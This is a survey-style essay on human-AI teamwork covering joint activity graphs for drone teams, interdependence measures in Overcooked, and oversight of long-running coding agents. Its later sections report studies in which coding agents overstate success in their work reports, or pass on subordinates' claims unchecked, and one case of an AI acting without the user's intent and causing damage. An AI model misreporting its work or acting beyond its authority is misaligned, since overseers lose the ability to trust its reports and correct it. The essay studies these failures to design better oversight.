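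A joint activity graph keeps the table's breakdown of the work but drops the colours and the columns for team members. Vignati and colleagues left out the team and its strategy because both may change during the work, and the engine tracks them separately. One drawback is that the graph can't show the yellow rating for a step that a robot can do but not reliably.

### The five parts of a graph

Every activity in a graph, large or small, has the same five parts:

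activity = ⟨J, s, I, O, B⟩.

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| J, child activities | The smaller activities that make up this one |
| s, synthesis function | The rule for working out this activity's outputs from its inputs and its children's outputs |
| I, inputs | The information the activity needs |
| O, outputs | The results it produces |
| B, bindings | The links that carry data from a provider to a consumer |

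In an example from the paper, going to lunch consists of eating and paying. The synthesis function is "and" because lunch succeeds only if both parts do. With "or", eating and leaving without paying would also count as success.

As Vignati and colleagues define it, a binding can start at one of the activity's own inputs or a child's output, and end at a child's input or one of the activity's own outputs. Data can therefore pass from parent to child, from child to parent, or between two children of the same parent.

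Suppose two robots have to fetch papers from a safe in one hut, and the code for the safe is on a note in another hut. A graph for this job could be

fetch papers = ⟨{find code, open safe}, and, ∅, {papers}, {(code found, code needed), (papers taken, papers)}⟩.

The symbol ∅ means that the job as a whole has no inputs. The first binding carries the code from one child activity to the other, and the second passes the papers up as the result of the whole job. The first binding also fixes the order, because no robot can open the safe before somebody has found the code. The definition has no separate component for order. Vignati and colleagues assume that all activities can run in parallel unless something, such as a binding, prevents it.

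An activity without children is a leaf. Its function uses only its own inputs, and in practice it is a call to a machine or to a person's screen. The same graph would work if a person went to look for the code.

### What two robots have to tell each other

The order of the activities and the synthesis function together affect which messages matter. In the example jobs below, robot A goes to hut 1 and robot B is responsible for hut 2.

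| Order and function | Job | If A succeeds | If A fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel, "and" | Collect the two halves of a map, one from each hut | Nothing urgent | Tell B to stop |
| Parallel, "or" | Find a radio in either hut | Tell B to stop | Nothing urgent |
| Sequence, "and" | Find the code in hut 1, then open the safe in hut 2 | Send B the code | Tell B not to wait |
| Sequence, "or" | Fetch the radio from hut 1, or the spare from hut 2 if the first is missing | Tell B it isn't needed | Tell B to start |

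When robots A and B work in parallel, B needs to hear about different outcomes depending on whether the graph joins their tasks with "and" or "or". If they need both halves of a map, B should hear at once that A has failed to produce its half. If they need only one radio, B should hear at once that A has found one, but A's failure changes nothing because B is still looking. When they work in sequence, B is waiting for A and needs to hear whether A succeeded or failed. The graph then also needs a binding that carries that result to B, since otherwise nothing in it would make B wait.

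A designer could have A report everything in all four cases, but B would then get messages it doesn't need. The software can use the graph to work out which report B needs, so nobody has to write a separate rule for each job.

### Deciding who needs to know

Vignati and colleagues judge that a new piece of information matters to an activity if the activity is under way and the information matches one of its inputs. The information can instead match an input of an earlier activity whose output the current activity uses, either directly or through other activities.

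Their example is a drone following a planned path. Path-following takes only the path as input, but an earlier activity planned that path from a list of obstacles, so news of another obstacle is relevant to the drone in flight. If the programmer had not made the obstacle list an input to the planning step, the software would have had no way to tell that the news was relevant. Vignati and colleagues report that the more inputs a behaviour had, the better the team could adapt it.

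The engine also tracks who is taking part in each activity, and this narrows down who should receive a piece of information. The code for the safe, for example, should go to the robots fetching the papers, not to one charging its battery. The information two agents need to share also depends on whether they are taking part in the same instance of an activity. Two drones laying mines together on the left of a field are doing one job, while a drone on the left and another in the centre are doing two jobs of the same kind.

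Such bindings express hard interdependence because the consumer cannot start without the provider. Soft interdependence arises mostly through the relevance check, as when a teammate reports an obstacle that the drone would otherwise have noticed later. But the check only classifies information as relevant or not, so the team's strategy must determine whether relevant information is worth an interruption.

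Vignati and colleagues also write that inputs satisfy the requirements for observability, predictability and directability. This is plausible for software teammates, which can read an activity's inputs, predict what will follow and change the inputs. People need time to react and a display that makes the inputs intelligible. The engine can show people a proposed action and let them accept it, reject it or suggest another, but inputs alone don't provide the display, the time or these options.

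### Task networks and behaviour trees

Engineers already had ways to break work into a hierarchy. A hierarchical task network is a planning method that splits a compound task into smaller ones until it reaches actions an agent can perform. A behaviour tree, which comes from video games, is a hierarchy of behaviours that software checks, typically several times a second, to choose what an agent does next.

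Vignati and colleagues object that task networks allow parallel work but ignore the complications it causes, and that research on them seldom covers how the results of the parts combine. They also object that engineers designed behaviour trees for single agents. The trees do not store their state, and behaviours exchange data through a shared store outside the tree, often called a blackboard, so a designer cannot see from the tree which behaviours depend on each other. Joint activity graphs make these dependencies explicit. They also respond to events, such as a teammate's report, without constant rechecking.

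The people who built the new tool also made the comparison. A table in Johnson's slides describes the data structure of behaviour trees as "Spaghetti". Vignati and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour trees have a node for parallel work and that other researchers have tried to extend them to several agents. They did not report games between a team using graphs and a team using either of the older methods, which would have shown whether the difference matters in play.

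The closest ancestor of joint activity graphs is TÆMS, a framework from Keith Decker's 1995 thesis on coordinating small groups of agents. Decker formalised relationships in which one task enables another or merely facilitates it, with effects on quality and duration. These relationships are close to hard and soft interdependence, which means that much of the formal work was almost thirty years old. Vignati and colleagues acknowledge this and name the three criteria as their addition.

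### State, structure, skills and strategy

To decide what the graph and the engine had to handle, the group started from Johnson and Vera's framework, which sorts teamwork into four categories. Vignati and colleagues add finer divisions.

| Heading | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State | Information and resources that teammates share | Two people need the same hammer |
| Structure | How a team divides the work and itself, and recombines the results | Engineers can get parts only through the purchasing department |
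| Skills | Ways of coordinating | Saying "I've finished with the hammer" |
| Strategy | Choosing when and how to coordinate, and for what aim | Preferring speed to quality today |

A robot can easily copy information, such as a map, to all its teammates, but it cannot do this with a resource such as a hammer.

The paper treats state, structure, skills and strategy all as kinds of interdependence, though only state and structure create a need to coordinate. Skills and strategy are means of meeting that need. Somebody waiting for the hammer depends on her colleague however she finds out that he has finished. She can watch him, which occupies her attention but requires no effort from him, or she can ask him to tell her, which takes effort from both but leaves her free to do something else.

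In the software, the graph describes structure and the flow of information. The engine supplies some standard skills, such as announcing that an activity is complete, and a programmer writes the strategy. In 2019 Johnson and Vera had complained that engineers fixed structural interdependence in the code at design time, so intelligent systems could not reason about it when circumstances changed.

### Drones, mines and two flags

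The group tested the graphs in a version of capture the flag that it built for DARPA's CREATE, a programme on machine teams that have to cope with unexpected missions without central control.

Each side has drones and small ground units. A drone can find the enemy's flag, pick it up and carry it home. The ground units cannot move, so drones must carry them into position, where they act as mines that send enemy drones back to their base. Drones can also send an enemy drone back by outnumbering it. Both drones and ground units see only a short distance, which makes reports from teammates valuable.

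The designers chose these rules to mix different kinds of joint work. One drone can carry the flag alone, each extra mine adds to the defence, and outnumbering an opponent requires several drones to act together.

Most of the disturbances arose in play:

| Disturbance | How the team adapted |
|---|---|
| The enemy sent the attacking drones back to base | Another drone noticed that nobody was going for the flag and took over |
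| Two drones tried to place the same ground unit | They settled it by who came first or who was closer, and the other chose a different unit |
| The flag or an enemy turned up somewhere new | Drones planned new paths |
| The enemy took the team's own flag | Drones left other work to intercept the carrier |

Drones steered around enemies that only a distant teammate could see, although nobody had specifically programmed that behaviour. The software treated a teammate as one more sensor, with its own delay, accuracy and reliability, so it processed a radio report the same way as a sighting by the drone's own camera. Ground units that could not move still served as scouts and could help plan a path.

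The most instructive episode was a failure by a drone that was carrying a ground unit when the enemy stopped the teammate going for the flag. The drone correctly changed its priority and flew to the flag, but it couldn't pick the flag up because it was still holding the ground unit, and it kept trying. The graph specified what the drone should do next but not how it should leave its current task. Vignati and colleagues concluded that interruption needs its own procedures, such as putting down what a robot is carrying.

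### What the games measured

The simulated teams ranged from five members (two drones and three ground units) to 23 (20 drones and three ground units). With real hardware, the group played only five-a-side and six-a-side games because of safety and space constraints. They used the same graph for every game.

Every player in these games was a machine, although the paper uses "agent" for both people and machines and the engine could connect to a person's screen.

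Vignati and colleagues use fully centralised teams as a rough baseline and conclude that their distributed teams did at least as well and coped better with communication breakdowns, failed agents and the loss of a member. They give no scores, number of games or statistical test for this, and they only describe how the teams adapted. They could have reported how often each side won, how long it took to recover after losing an attacker, or how often one agent's action supplied what another's needed, which *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) counts from recorded actions.

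Even with figures, a comparison with the centrally controlled baseline would test where a team should make its decisions, not whether the graph helps. Both kinds of team could use the same graph, because the engine can run as one copy for the whole team or one for each member. A test of the graph itself would give two distributed teams the same vehicles and sensors but let only one use the information about who is doing what. The games are good evidence that the software works and that one description of the work can drive teams of very different sizes, but they do not show whether the graph makes a team perform better.

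### Following people through a search

Another DARPA programme, Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST), used the graphs to track what people were doing rather than to drive machines. Teams of three searched for victims in the video game Minecraft. *TRIBE* (2026), a later analysis of the data, reports two trials of 17 minutes each. Huang, Freeman and colleagues describe in *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) Study 3* how software components measured the state of the team and passed the results to an artificial advisor, which decided whether to offer advice. IHMC's component used a graph to report changes in what each player was doing.

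Two of its messages, from data hosted by the ToMCAT project, show some of what such a graph can record. In one, from October 2022, a player has discovered the activity "search-area", which has a location as its input and one child activity, getting in range. In the other, from November 2022, a player completes a "search-area" activity after 962 milliseconds, which would be very quick for a careful search. The software may have marked the activity complete once the player came within range, in which case the record doesn't show whether the player noticed anything there.

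Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions*, built an advisor that used IHMC's component as one of seven sources. It treated progress through the joint activities as a sign of good coordination. Compared with teams that had other advisors, the 13 teams it advised had the lowest mission scores and the worst record of finishing what they started, but the best score for collective effort, ahead of teams with a human advisor. They had also tended to be weaker players before the trials, and their advisor intervened least.

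These results don't show whether the graph helped, because the advisor also drew on six other sources and nobody tested it without the graph. Performance on the task was also hard to improve with advice of any kind. Across the whole programme, teams with a human advisor did not perform significantly better than teams with no advisor. In ASU News' *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* (2024), a researcher describes AI's ability to supply the right information at the right time as "a bit limited".

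### Describing the work in advance

Somebody has to write the graph before the team can use it. Vignati and colleagues stress that a graph is a set of alternatives rather than a plan. The drones did combine known activities in ways nobody had spelled out, but they could not add new activities. *DARPA-USAF Integration*, an award record for follow-on work, describes the drones in the simplest case as choosing from a "pre-defined" playlist of behaviours.

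Capture the flag suits this approach because its rules define success. All but one of the synthesis functions in the game were standard logical ones such as "and" and "or". Such a function is much harder to write for two people drafting a policy, who may learn what a good result looks like only by arguing about it. Vignati and colleagues acknowledge that goals can change during the work and that an adaptive team should be able to redraw the boundaries between tasks. Their games did not test this because they used one fixed graph.

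The other difficulty is that an analyst can leave something out. Forgetting a teammate may do no harm here, because the graph names no team and the engine can account for members who come and go. Forgetting an input is worse. If the path planner has no input for wind, a teammate's report of a gale matches nothing, so the software will treat it as irrelevant and give no sign that anything is missing.

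Designers can look for such gaps before they build. *A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human-Robot Coordination* (2025) explores designs for systems that do not exist yet by linking functions to the resources they need or produce, including information, and simulating how the work unfolds over time. This may reveal a missing dependency earlier, but designers still have to think of the functions and resources that go into the model.

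When a team includes people, an activity missing from the graph may be the team's best idea. For example, rescuers who find the stairs gone might stop to work out a way in through the house next door. If the graph doesn't include that activity, an advisor that depends on it could mistake them for idle. The advisor that Pynadath and colleagues built was designed to ask a team that had been mostly idle for a while whether something was wrong.

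## Measuring who helps whom in a cooking game

The drones in capture the flag helped each other, but nobody published a count of how often. Upasana Biswas and three colleagues at Arizona State University offer a way to count such help in *Who is Helping Whom?*, published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026. They applied it to Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup, to find out whether AI agents with high scores cooperate with their partners.

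*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) introduced the simplified version of Overcooked that many researchers use. A cook can move in four directions, wait, or interact with whatever she is facing. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each soup earns both cooks 20 points, regardless of who did the work. The paper used the total reward over 400 steps as a proxy for the ability to coordinate, on the grounds that a team needs good coordination to score highly.

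That reasoning holds better in some kitchens than in others. In the Forced Coordination layout, neither cook can serve a soup alone, so the interdependence is hard. In Counter Circuit, a cook can carry onions round to the pot herself or, less obviously, pass them to her partner over the counter. The team can score without passing, so that interdependence is soft.

The score also doesn't show how the cooks divide the work. In an Overcooked study in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people playing with an AI partner tended to deliver the dishes and leave the onions to the AI, with no observable change in the team's performance.

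### When an action counts as help

Biswas and colleagues translate each recorded game into a form of STRIPS, a notation from AI planning. In STRIPS, an action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before an agent can do it, and effects, which are facts it makes true or false. Let add(a) be the facts that action a makes true, and pre(b) the preconditions of action b. If one agent does a at time t and the other does b at a later time t′, the two actions are interdependent when

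add(a) ∩ pre(b) ≠ ∅, with t < t′.

In words, one agent's earlier action produces a condition that the other's later action needs. Passing an onion over the counter is a simple case:

| Step | Cook | Action | Needs | Makes true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Puts an onion on the counter | A is holding the onion | The onion is on the counter |
| 2 | B | Picks it up | The onion is on the counter | B is holding the onion |
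| 3 | B | Puts it in the pot | B is holding the onion | The onion is in the pot |

The link between steps 1 and 2 counts as interdependence because A created the condition that B needed. Step 3 also depends on step 2, but B did both, so that link doesn't count.

The study treats a link as constructive only if it passes two more tests. It must be goal-reaching, meaning that it contributes to a team goal, here a delivered soup. It must also be non-looping, so an exchange that only returns things to where they were does not count. Suppose B puts the onion back on the counter instead of in the pot, and A picks it up again. The recording now contains two links between the cooks, one in each direction, but A is holding the same onion as before and the team has gained nothing.

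Both tests are necessary. If A later carries that onion to the pot herself and the team delivers the soup, the onion has reached the goal, so only the non-looping test excludes the pointless exchange. If B instead leaves the onion in a far corner until the game ends, there is no loop, so only the goal-reaching test excludes the exchange.

Under a strict reading, the definition also covers help given through a shared pot. A cook can serve a soup only when it is ready, and it may be ready because her partner added the onions. Two cooks who each fill and empty their own pot don't help each other in this way.

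### High rewards with little interdependence

Biswas and colleagues tested leading agents that other researchers had called cooperative because they earned high rewards. One was trained with maximum entropy population-based training (MEP), in which an agent practises with a varied group of artificial partners. The study paired the agents with software models of human players and with 36 people, five in a pilot and 31 in the final study. The teams played in two kitchens, one that required cooperation and one that left it optional.

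The agents earned high rewards, but interdependence was consistently low across the teams. The relation between the two measures differed sharply between the kitchens:

| Kitchen | Correlation between interdependence and reward | Share of variation in common |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation required | 0.81 | 66% |
| Cooperation optional | 0.19 | 4% |

The last column is the square of the correlation. In the optional kitchen, an observer who knew a team's reward could infer almost nothing about how much the partners relied on each other.

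Reward and cooperation are highly correlated in the other kitchen partly because the walls force the cooks to cooperate. Suppose one cook has all the onions and dishes, and the other has the pots and the serving area. Every soup then takes at least four hand-overs, three onions and a dish, so a team that delivers ten soups must have made at least 40. The optional kitchen is a more informative test because the cooks can choose whether to cooperate.

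The figure of 0.19 is not precise. If it came from 31 independent teams, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −0.18 to 0.51, which includes no relationship and a moderate one. The same calculation for the required kitchen gives about 0.64 to 0.90, so the difference between the kitchens would be hard to put down to chance. (One of MEP's results also needs checking: its figure with a scripted partner is 0.83 in a table and 1.83 in the text.)

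A raw count of links has another weakness, which is that busy teams will tend to have more of them. *Teams without teams* (2026), which measures collaboration from records of people's contributions to shared work, divides by the total:

interdependence share = (actions that build on somebody else's) ÷ (all actions).

A team with twelve links in 100 actions has a share of 12 per cent, and a team with twelve in 400 has a share of 3 per cent. The second team may have delivered more soup, but its members relied on each other for a smaller share of their actions.

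### Why the agents rarely cooperated

One explanation is that the agents never learned to take account of their partners. A later paper, *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026), points out that training with many different partners can produce a single way of playing that works tolerably with all of them, or even an agent that ignores its partner. The reward does not discourage this as long as the team delivers the soup.

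Their remedy is to first train artificial partners that adapt to a set of fixed players, and then train the agent with those adaptive partners. In a version of Overcooked where each dish needs an ingredient from both cooks, the resulting agents learned to wait and to take the initiative, and did better than earlier agents in a test with 25 people. Because every recipe there requires both cooks, the result shows that agents can become better at agreeing on a dish, but not whether they would choose to cooperate if they could cook alone.

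Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, offer a more mundane reason for failures with new partners: the agents meet situations they have never practised. A partner who leaves plates on unusual counters can bring an agent to a standstill, even though it has all the skills it needs to continue. The team trained ten agents in the ordinary way and ten more that started their practice games from a wider range of situations. Each agent still practised only with itself. These were the average rewards in two of the five kitchens:

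| Kitchen and training | With itself | With other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination, ordinary | 199 | 138 |
| Forced Coordination, wider range | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit, ordinary | 163 | 59 |
| Counter Circuit, wider range | 184 | 140 |

Wider practice removed nearly all of the gap in Forced Coordination and more than half of it in Counter Circuit. Agents that fail with unfamiliar partners may therefore not need to learn teamwork. But these figures measure reward, and the tests involved no people. An agent with wide experience could still ignore an onion that its partner had put on the counter, so the experiment doesn't explain the low interdependence that Biswas's group found.

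### Whether low interdependence is a fault

The case against relying on reward is strong when one party can do the whole job. An agent that delivers ten soups while its partner stands in a corner earns the same 200 points as two cooks who deliver five each. A buyer who saw only the score could mistake this agent for a good teammate until it faced a job it couldn't do alone. If the value of teaming comes from exploiting interdependence, as coactive design holds, the reward in a kitchen where cooperation is optional can't show whether a team has exploited any.

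But the lone cook may have made the right choice. Suppose, using invented figures, that each cook needs 80 steps to make a soup alone. Two cooks working separately deliver ten soups in 400 steps, with no interdependence. If passing onions lets them finish a soup every 36 steps, they deliver eleven. But if they also lose six steps per soup waiting for each other, each soup takes 42 steps and they deliver nine, so the more interdependent team does worse than the two cooks working separately.

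*Certifying cooperation* (2026) states that a low value may therefore mean either that cooperation was unnecessary or that the team failed to cooperate. It objects that the Overcooked study assumes somebody already knows whether a kitchen requires cooperation. A person can see this from the layout of a small kitchen, but Zhang and Kambhampati proved in *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning* (2014) that determining it for planning problems in general is computationally intractable. Kambhampati also co-wrote the Overcooked study.

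When a kitchen doesn't require cooperation, help may or may not be worth giving, so a fairer yardstick would be the number of links in the best joint plan. A team that makes two hand-overs has probably missed an opportunity if the best plan has 20, but zero is a good result if the best plan has none. The 2019 paper computed near-optimal joint plans for Overcooked, but the computation was feasible for only two of its five kitchens. The best plan for two perfect players may also be a poor standard for a person who moves more slowly and makes mistakes.

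Biswas and colleagues are right that reward isn't a valid measure of cooperation. But their results don't establish that the agents should have cooperated more in the kitchen where cooperation was optional. Establishing that would require a comparison in which the same teams scored higher, or coped better with a setback, when they passed more items to each other.

### Warnings, forecasts and corrections

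The count also leaves out much of what coactive design means by support, including most soft interdependence. For example, if one cook warns the other that she is coming through with a plate and he steps aside, the count leaves out her warning because she produced nothing he needed in order to move.

*On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how much such help can matter. The researchers trained separate software to predict an Overcooked agent's next three moves and drew the predictions on the screen as arrows. Some of the 87 participants saw these predictions, some saw random ones and some saw none. Each person played ten 80-second games, one with each of two agents in each of five kitchens.

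The real predictions raised the reward significantly in four of the five kitchens, while the random ones made no notable difference. In those four kitchens, the people who saw the real predictions also reported that they could anticipate the agent better. The predictions matched only 60 to 87 per cent of the agent's moves, depending on the kitchen and the agent. The agents were the same in every group, so the gain came from the predictability that the display added. In one recorded case, the agent could reach the serving area by two routes, and the arrows let the person keep out of its way. Counting hand-overs would not measure avoided collisions like this one.

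The exception was a large kitchen called Clear Division, where one cook naturally fills the pots and the other serves. Their routes hardly cross, so the forecasts had little to improve. Yet they are highly interdependent by the STRIPS definition, because the server needs the soup her partner started. The number of links is therefore a poor guide to how much coordination support a team needs.

The formalism can represent some information. An example in the appendix of *Who is Helping Whom?* counts shared knowledge of a victim's location as interdependence, since a rescuer has to know where to go. But the analyst must list that knowledge as a precondition, just as someone building a joint activity graph has to list an input. Corrections are harder to represent. If a person stops an agent from carrying a fourth onion to a full pot, the benefit comes from avoiding an action, and the recording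 doesn't include actions that were avoided.

To measure observability, predictability and directability, researchers would have to record more than actions and their effects:

| Criterion | What to record | A possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | What each party could perceive, and what it took to be true | Share of relevant facts that it had right when it needed them |
| Predictability | Each party's forecast of the other's next move | Share of forecasts that came true in time to be useful |
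| Directability | Requests, warnings and corrections, and what the other party did next | Share that changed its behaviour for the better |

The game would also have to give each player information the other lacks. In the original Overcooked, both cooks can see the whole kitchen, so it barely tests observability. Gessler and colleagues built their new version to hide information, for example by limiting how far a cook can see. The accuracy figures from Wang's experiment are close to a predictability score, but they describe the software's forecasts. To measure predictability directly, researchers could pause the game and ask the person where the agent was about to go.

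Directability has the most developed measures. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) records how often software agents truthfully supply what another agent has asked for. This rewards compliance, so an agent that granted every foolish request would get a perfect score. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Collab-Overcooked*, avoid the problem by counting only helpful responses:

responding capability = (responses that advance the task) ÷ (collaborations the task requires).

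They also have a corresponding score for asking for help. To judge which actions advance the task, they wrote out by hand the sequences of actions that would complete each of their 30 recipes. Nobody could do this for a search through a collapsed building. *Measuring the collaboration, not the agent* (2026) instead counts a person's interventions, such as rejecting or reordering the agent's proposals, and divides the improvement by the number of interventions. If five corrections cut a team's errors from 20 to 10, each correction reduced errors by two on average. A low figure could mean that the agent ignored the corrections, that the person chose them badly, or that there was little left to correct.

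## AI agents as colleagues

Agents built on language models have far more freedom than the cooks in Overcooked, who can choose among only six actions. A language model is software trained on large amounts of text to write more text, and it becomes an agent when a program lets it use tools, such as commands that edit files or search the web. A person can describe a task in a few loose sentences and leave the agent to work for hours. At the end, the agent writes a fluent account of what it did.

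In *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that people who work with these agents cannot be sure what the agent will do, whether what it writes is well founded, or whether it still follows the same aims and limits as last time. A new version of the model can change the agent's behaviour without the user noticing, so a user who had learned to predict it may have to start again. They also warn that a person and an agent can share an understanding of the work while the person loses real oversight of it. The paper is conceptual and offers no measurements of this, but it could plausibly happen on a long task.

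### A coding agent with a day's work

Suppose at nine in the morning a developer asks a coding agent to move an online shop's orders to a new database by the evening, without interrupting sales. The table below uses the colours of the interdependence analysis table, and the ratings are illustrative.

| Step | Agent performs | Developer supports | What the developer can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle what the task includes | Orange | Orange | The accountants still need the old orders |
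| Find every program that uses the old database | Yellow | Yellow | A monthly report runs on a colleague's computer |
| Rewrite the code | Green | Green | An example in the company's usual style |
| Test the new version | Yellow | Yellow | Knowledge of the odd orders that customers place |
| Switch the live shop over | Green | Orange | Her approval, which the company requires |

The agent could do the last step alone, and the developer is needed for it only because of a rule. The kitchen robot had the same kind of limit with knives.

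To give this help, she has to see what the agent has assumed about the task and which programs it has found. She has to predict when it will reach the switch and what it will do if she doesn't answer. She also has to be able to correct an assumption without losing the rest of the day's work. Coding agents typically provide a log of their actions, a plan to approve beforehand and a way to interrupt them.

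The log is the weakest of these. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never sought out its reasoning. This made sense because they mostly gave agents small tasks and could check the result. But if an agent does something every 20 seconds for eight hours, its log has 1,440 entries, which would take four hours to read at ten seconds each. Even after reading them all, the developer would find no entry for the report on her colleague's computer, because the agent never discovered it. A short list of the programs the agent found would be more useful, since she could notice what was missing.

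Developers relied much more on plans. Several of those interviewed treated the plan as an accurate representation of the work, and one said he didn't care what the agent did in between. But a plan can't include what the agent discovers after it is written. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 developers use agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each. One said that a plan never captures everything he wants, and that the agent fills the gaps with guesses that he sees only when he reviews the result.

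Park and colleagues also analysed 102 Reddit discussions, in which some developers described adding limits to their plans, such as which files the agent may change and what it must not touch. A limit can make an agent more predictable than a list of steps can. The steps may change during the day, but the developer can still count on the agent leaving the live orders alone, as long as the computer enforces the limit and the agent isn't just told to respect it.

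One problem with interrupting an agent is that the correction may not work. A developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed found that an agent did not get back on track when he redirected it, so he had to stop it, rewrite his instructions and start again. Starting again is a much more serious loss when the agent has been working for six hours rather than five minutes. Saving a version of the code after each step would let the developer return to the last good one.

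The other problem is that she may not be there. Park and colleagues started from Thomas Sheridan's account of supervisory control, which has stages for planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. They had to add a stage called "Wait", in which developers leave the agent alone and plan another task or watch videos. Some people on Reddit reported leaving agents to run for days. In the first 30 discussions that the researchers coded, 366 passages concerned reviewing finished work and only 73 concerned monitoring. (How often people write about a stage is only a rough guide to how long they spend on it.)

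The later a developer finds an agent's mistake, the more work she may have to redo, because the agent builds on it. If a wrong assumption is equally likely at any time in an eight-hour run, a developer who checks only at the end will find it, on average, after four hours of further work. If she checks every two hours, the average falls to one hour. But each check interrupts her own work, and a correction can mean reviewing everything again in case the agent changed something else. She would probably do better to check where a mistake would matter most, once after the list of programs and again before the switch.

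### Whether the agent's account is true

In the evening, the developer will probably start with the agent's own summary. She can read and understand it, so it seems to provide observability, but a false summary is worse for her than none because it gives her a reason not to look further.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorts agents' misleading claims about their work into types. Of these claims, 235 (69.3 per cent) overstated success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, compares the builders' final reports with the record of what they did. In all nine reports that the record did not support, the builder claimed that the work was complete. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the builder admitted partial completion or failure.

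The table gives two cases from the study of work reports and, in the last row, one from *AgentSWE*. The checks in the right-hand column are suggestions.

| What the agent reported | What had happened | A check that does not rely on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The work was done | 225 tests had passed, but the changes were not in the version awaiting approval | Open the version awaiting approval |
| A refresh would show all the most serious findings | The agent had raised a limit from 100 to 20,000, but the page still asked for 100 | Count the findings on the page |
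| The final program produced the required reports | The agent had never run the final version | Run the final version |

In each case the agent had done real work but claimed more than the work justified. An agent can do this without intending to deceive, and its intent makes little difference to the developer.

She can reasonably trust an admission of failure more than a claim of success. But this rule is based on few cases. Even if 13 per cent of such admissions were wrong, a set of 21 would contain no errors about one time in 20. The numbers also don't measure how often agents misreport. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 20,574 coding sessions by Tang and colleagues, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58 per cent of the misalignment episodes found. That is a share of the episodes, so the share of sessions with a false report could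 be much smaller.

The problem grows when one agent manages others. According to the same paper, Anthropic acknowledges that its model Opus 5 can pass on claims from agents working under it without verifying them. The developer then gets a second-hand report that the managing agent may not have checked.

To check such reports, the developer needs an independent observation from something the agent can neither write to nor switch off, such as a separate server that runs fixed tests on the final version of the code. Even a detailed log is not independent if the agent writes it about itself.

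Some common checks are less independent than they look. One developer in the Microsoft interviews had the agent run the tests and show him the results, because they were easier to review than the code. If the agent also wrote the tests, he depended on it to choose the tests, run them and report the results. Another developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and was more confident when they agreed. As with the pilot and the collision-avoidance system, a second check helps only with mistakes that the first one doesn't share. Both agents could easily overlook the report on the colleague's computer, for example.

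### What workers want from people and from AI

Workers seem to ask for more openness from AI than from each other. Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, interviewed 22 Microsoft employees and drew up a list of 75 qualities. They then surveyed 1,534 employees, of whom 732 rated the qualities for a human co-worker and 802 for an AI. The scale ran from 1, "detrimental", to 5, "essential". The researchers sorted the qualities into 11 kinds of co-worker, including these:

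| Kind of co-worker | Typical qualities | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-Up Colleague | Owns the outcome, shares credit, backs the team | 4.29 | 3.82 |
| Glue | Connects people, encourages and cares for them | 3.89 | 3.58 |
| Safe Pair of Hands | Has skill and judgement, follows through | 4.23 | 4.43 |
| Navigator | Shows its actions, sources, uncertainty and limits | 3.91 | 4.23 |
| Straight Talker | Is available, knows the field, does not simply agree | 3.98 | 4.35 |

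The Navigator comes close to describing observability. Respondents could often learn about a human colleague's progress and doubts through conversation, but they wanted an AI to state its own so they could judge its output and catch its errors.

Respondents were more divided about initiative. Some wanted an AI to notice what they needed before they asked, but one described an AI that acted when the respondent had not meant to, leaving damage to repair. An interviewee said the worst case was being responsible for decisions an AI had made that they should have made themselves. These are demands for directability, and they concern the agent's authority to act more than its skill.

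The survey measured what people say they want, but did not test whether having it helps them work better. All respondents worked for one company, which sells AI products, and only about 7.7 per cent of the 20,000 people invited gave usable answers. Respondents were also thinking of AI tools of all kinds, so their views may not apply to an agent that works unattended for a day.

Choudhuri and colleagues also asked respondents what they considered good or bad practice when a colleague uses AI on work that reaches them. In 630 of the 991 usable answers, respondents said that the colleague should read and check the work before sending it. In 187, they complained that people saved themselves time by leaving the checking to the recipient. Only 118 respondents asked colleagues to say that they had used AI. An analysis of the database job should therefore have a column for whoever inherits the new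 code.

### When the work moves on and the documents do not

The person who inherits the code also needs to know why it was written that way. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues argue in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (2026) that shared understanding drifts as work passes between people, agents and documents. A written goal stays in the project folder after people have changed their minds about it, and an agent that reads the folder may treat it as current.

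The evidence comes from three cases at work. In a small scientific team, an agent asked the members structured questions before an analysis, and three people gave three different answers to one of the questions. The questions helped the team agree, but much of the discussion was never recorded in the files. Colleagues who took over the code could see what it did but often not why.

Members of a seven-person machine learning team believed they shared an objective but differed slightly on priorities or what counted as success. They often noticed these differences only at the next meeting. Agents widened the differences by increasing the amount of code and analysis beyond what any one person understood.

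The third case was the researchers' own shared workspace, which they used from March to October 2026. Agents consulted written goals and specifications first, but the team's thinking often changed without these documents being updated. The workspace also held 186 meeting transcripts, so a newer decision could be hard to find even when it was recorded there.

Lindley and colleagues describe the pattern as a cycle in which people build a shared understanding, act on it, drift apart and rebuild it. They recommend rebuilding before a step that would be hard to undo or would spread a mistake to others. Suppose the developer in the database job learns at a two o'clock meeting that the accountants want both databases to run until the end of the year. The agent's log and plan may be accurate, and it may be doing exactly what she asked for that morning. The other half of observability has failed,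 because the agent has no way to perceive that the team's goal has changed.

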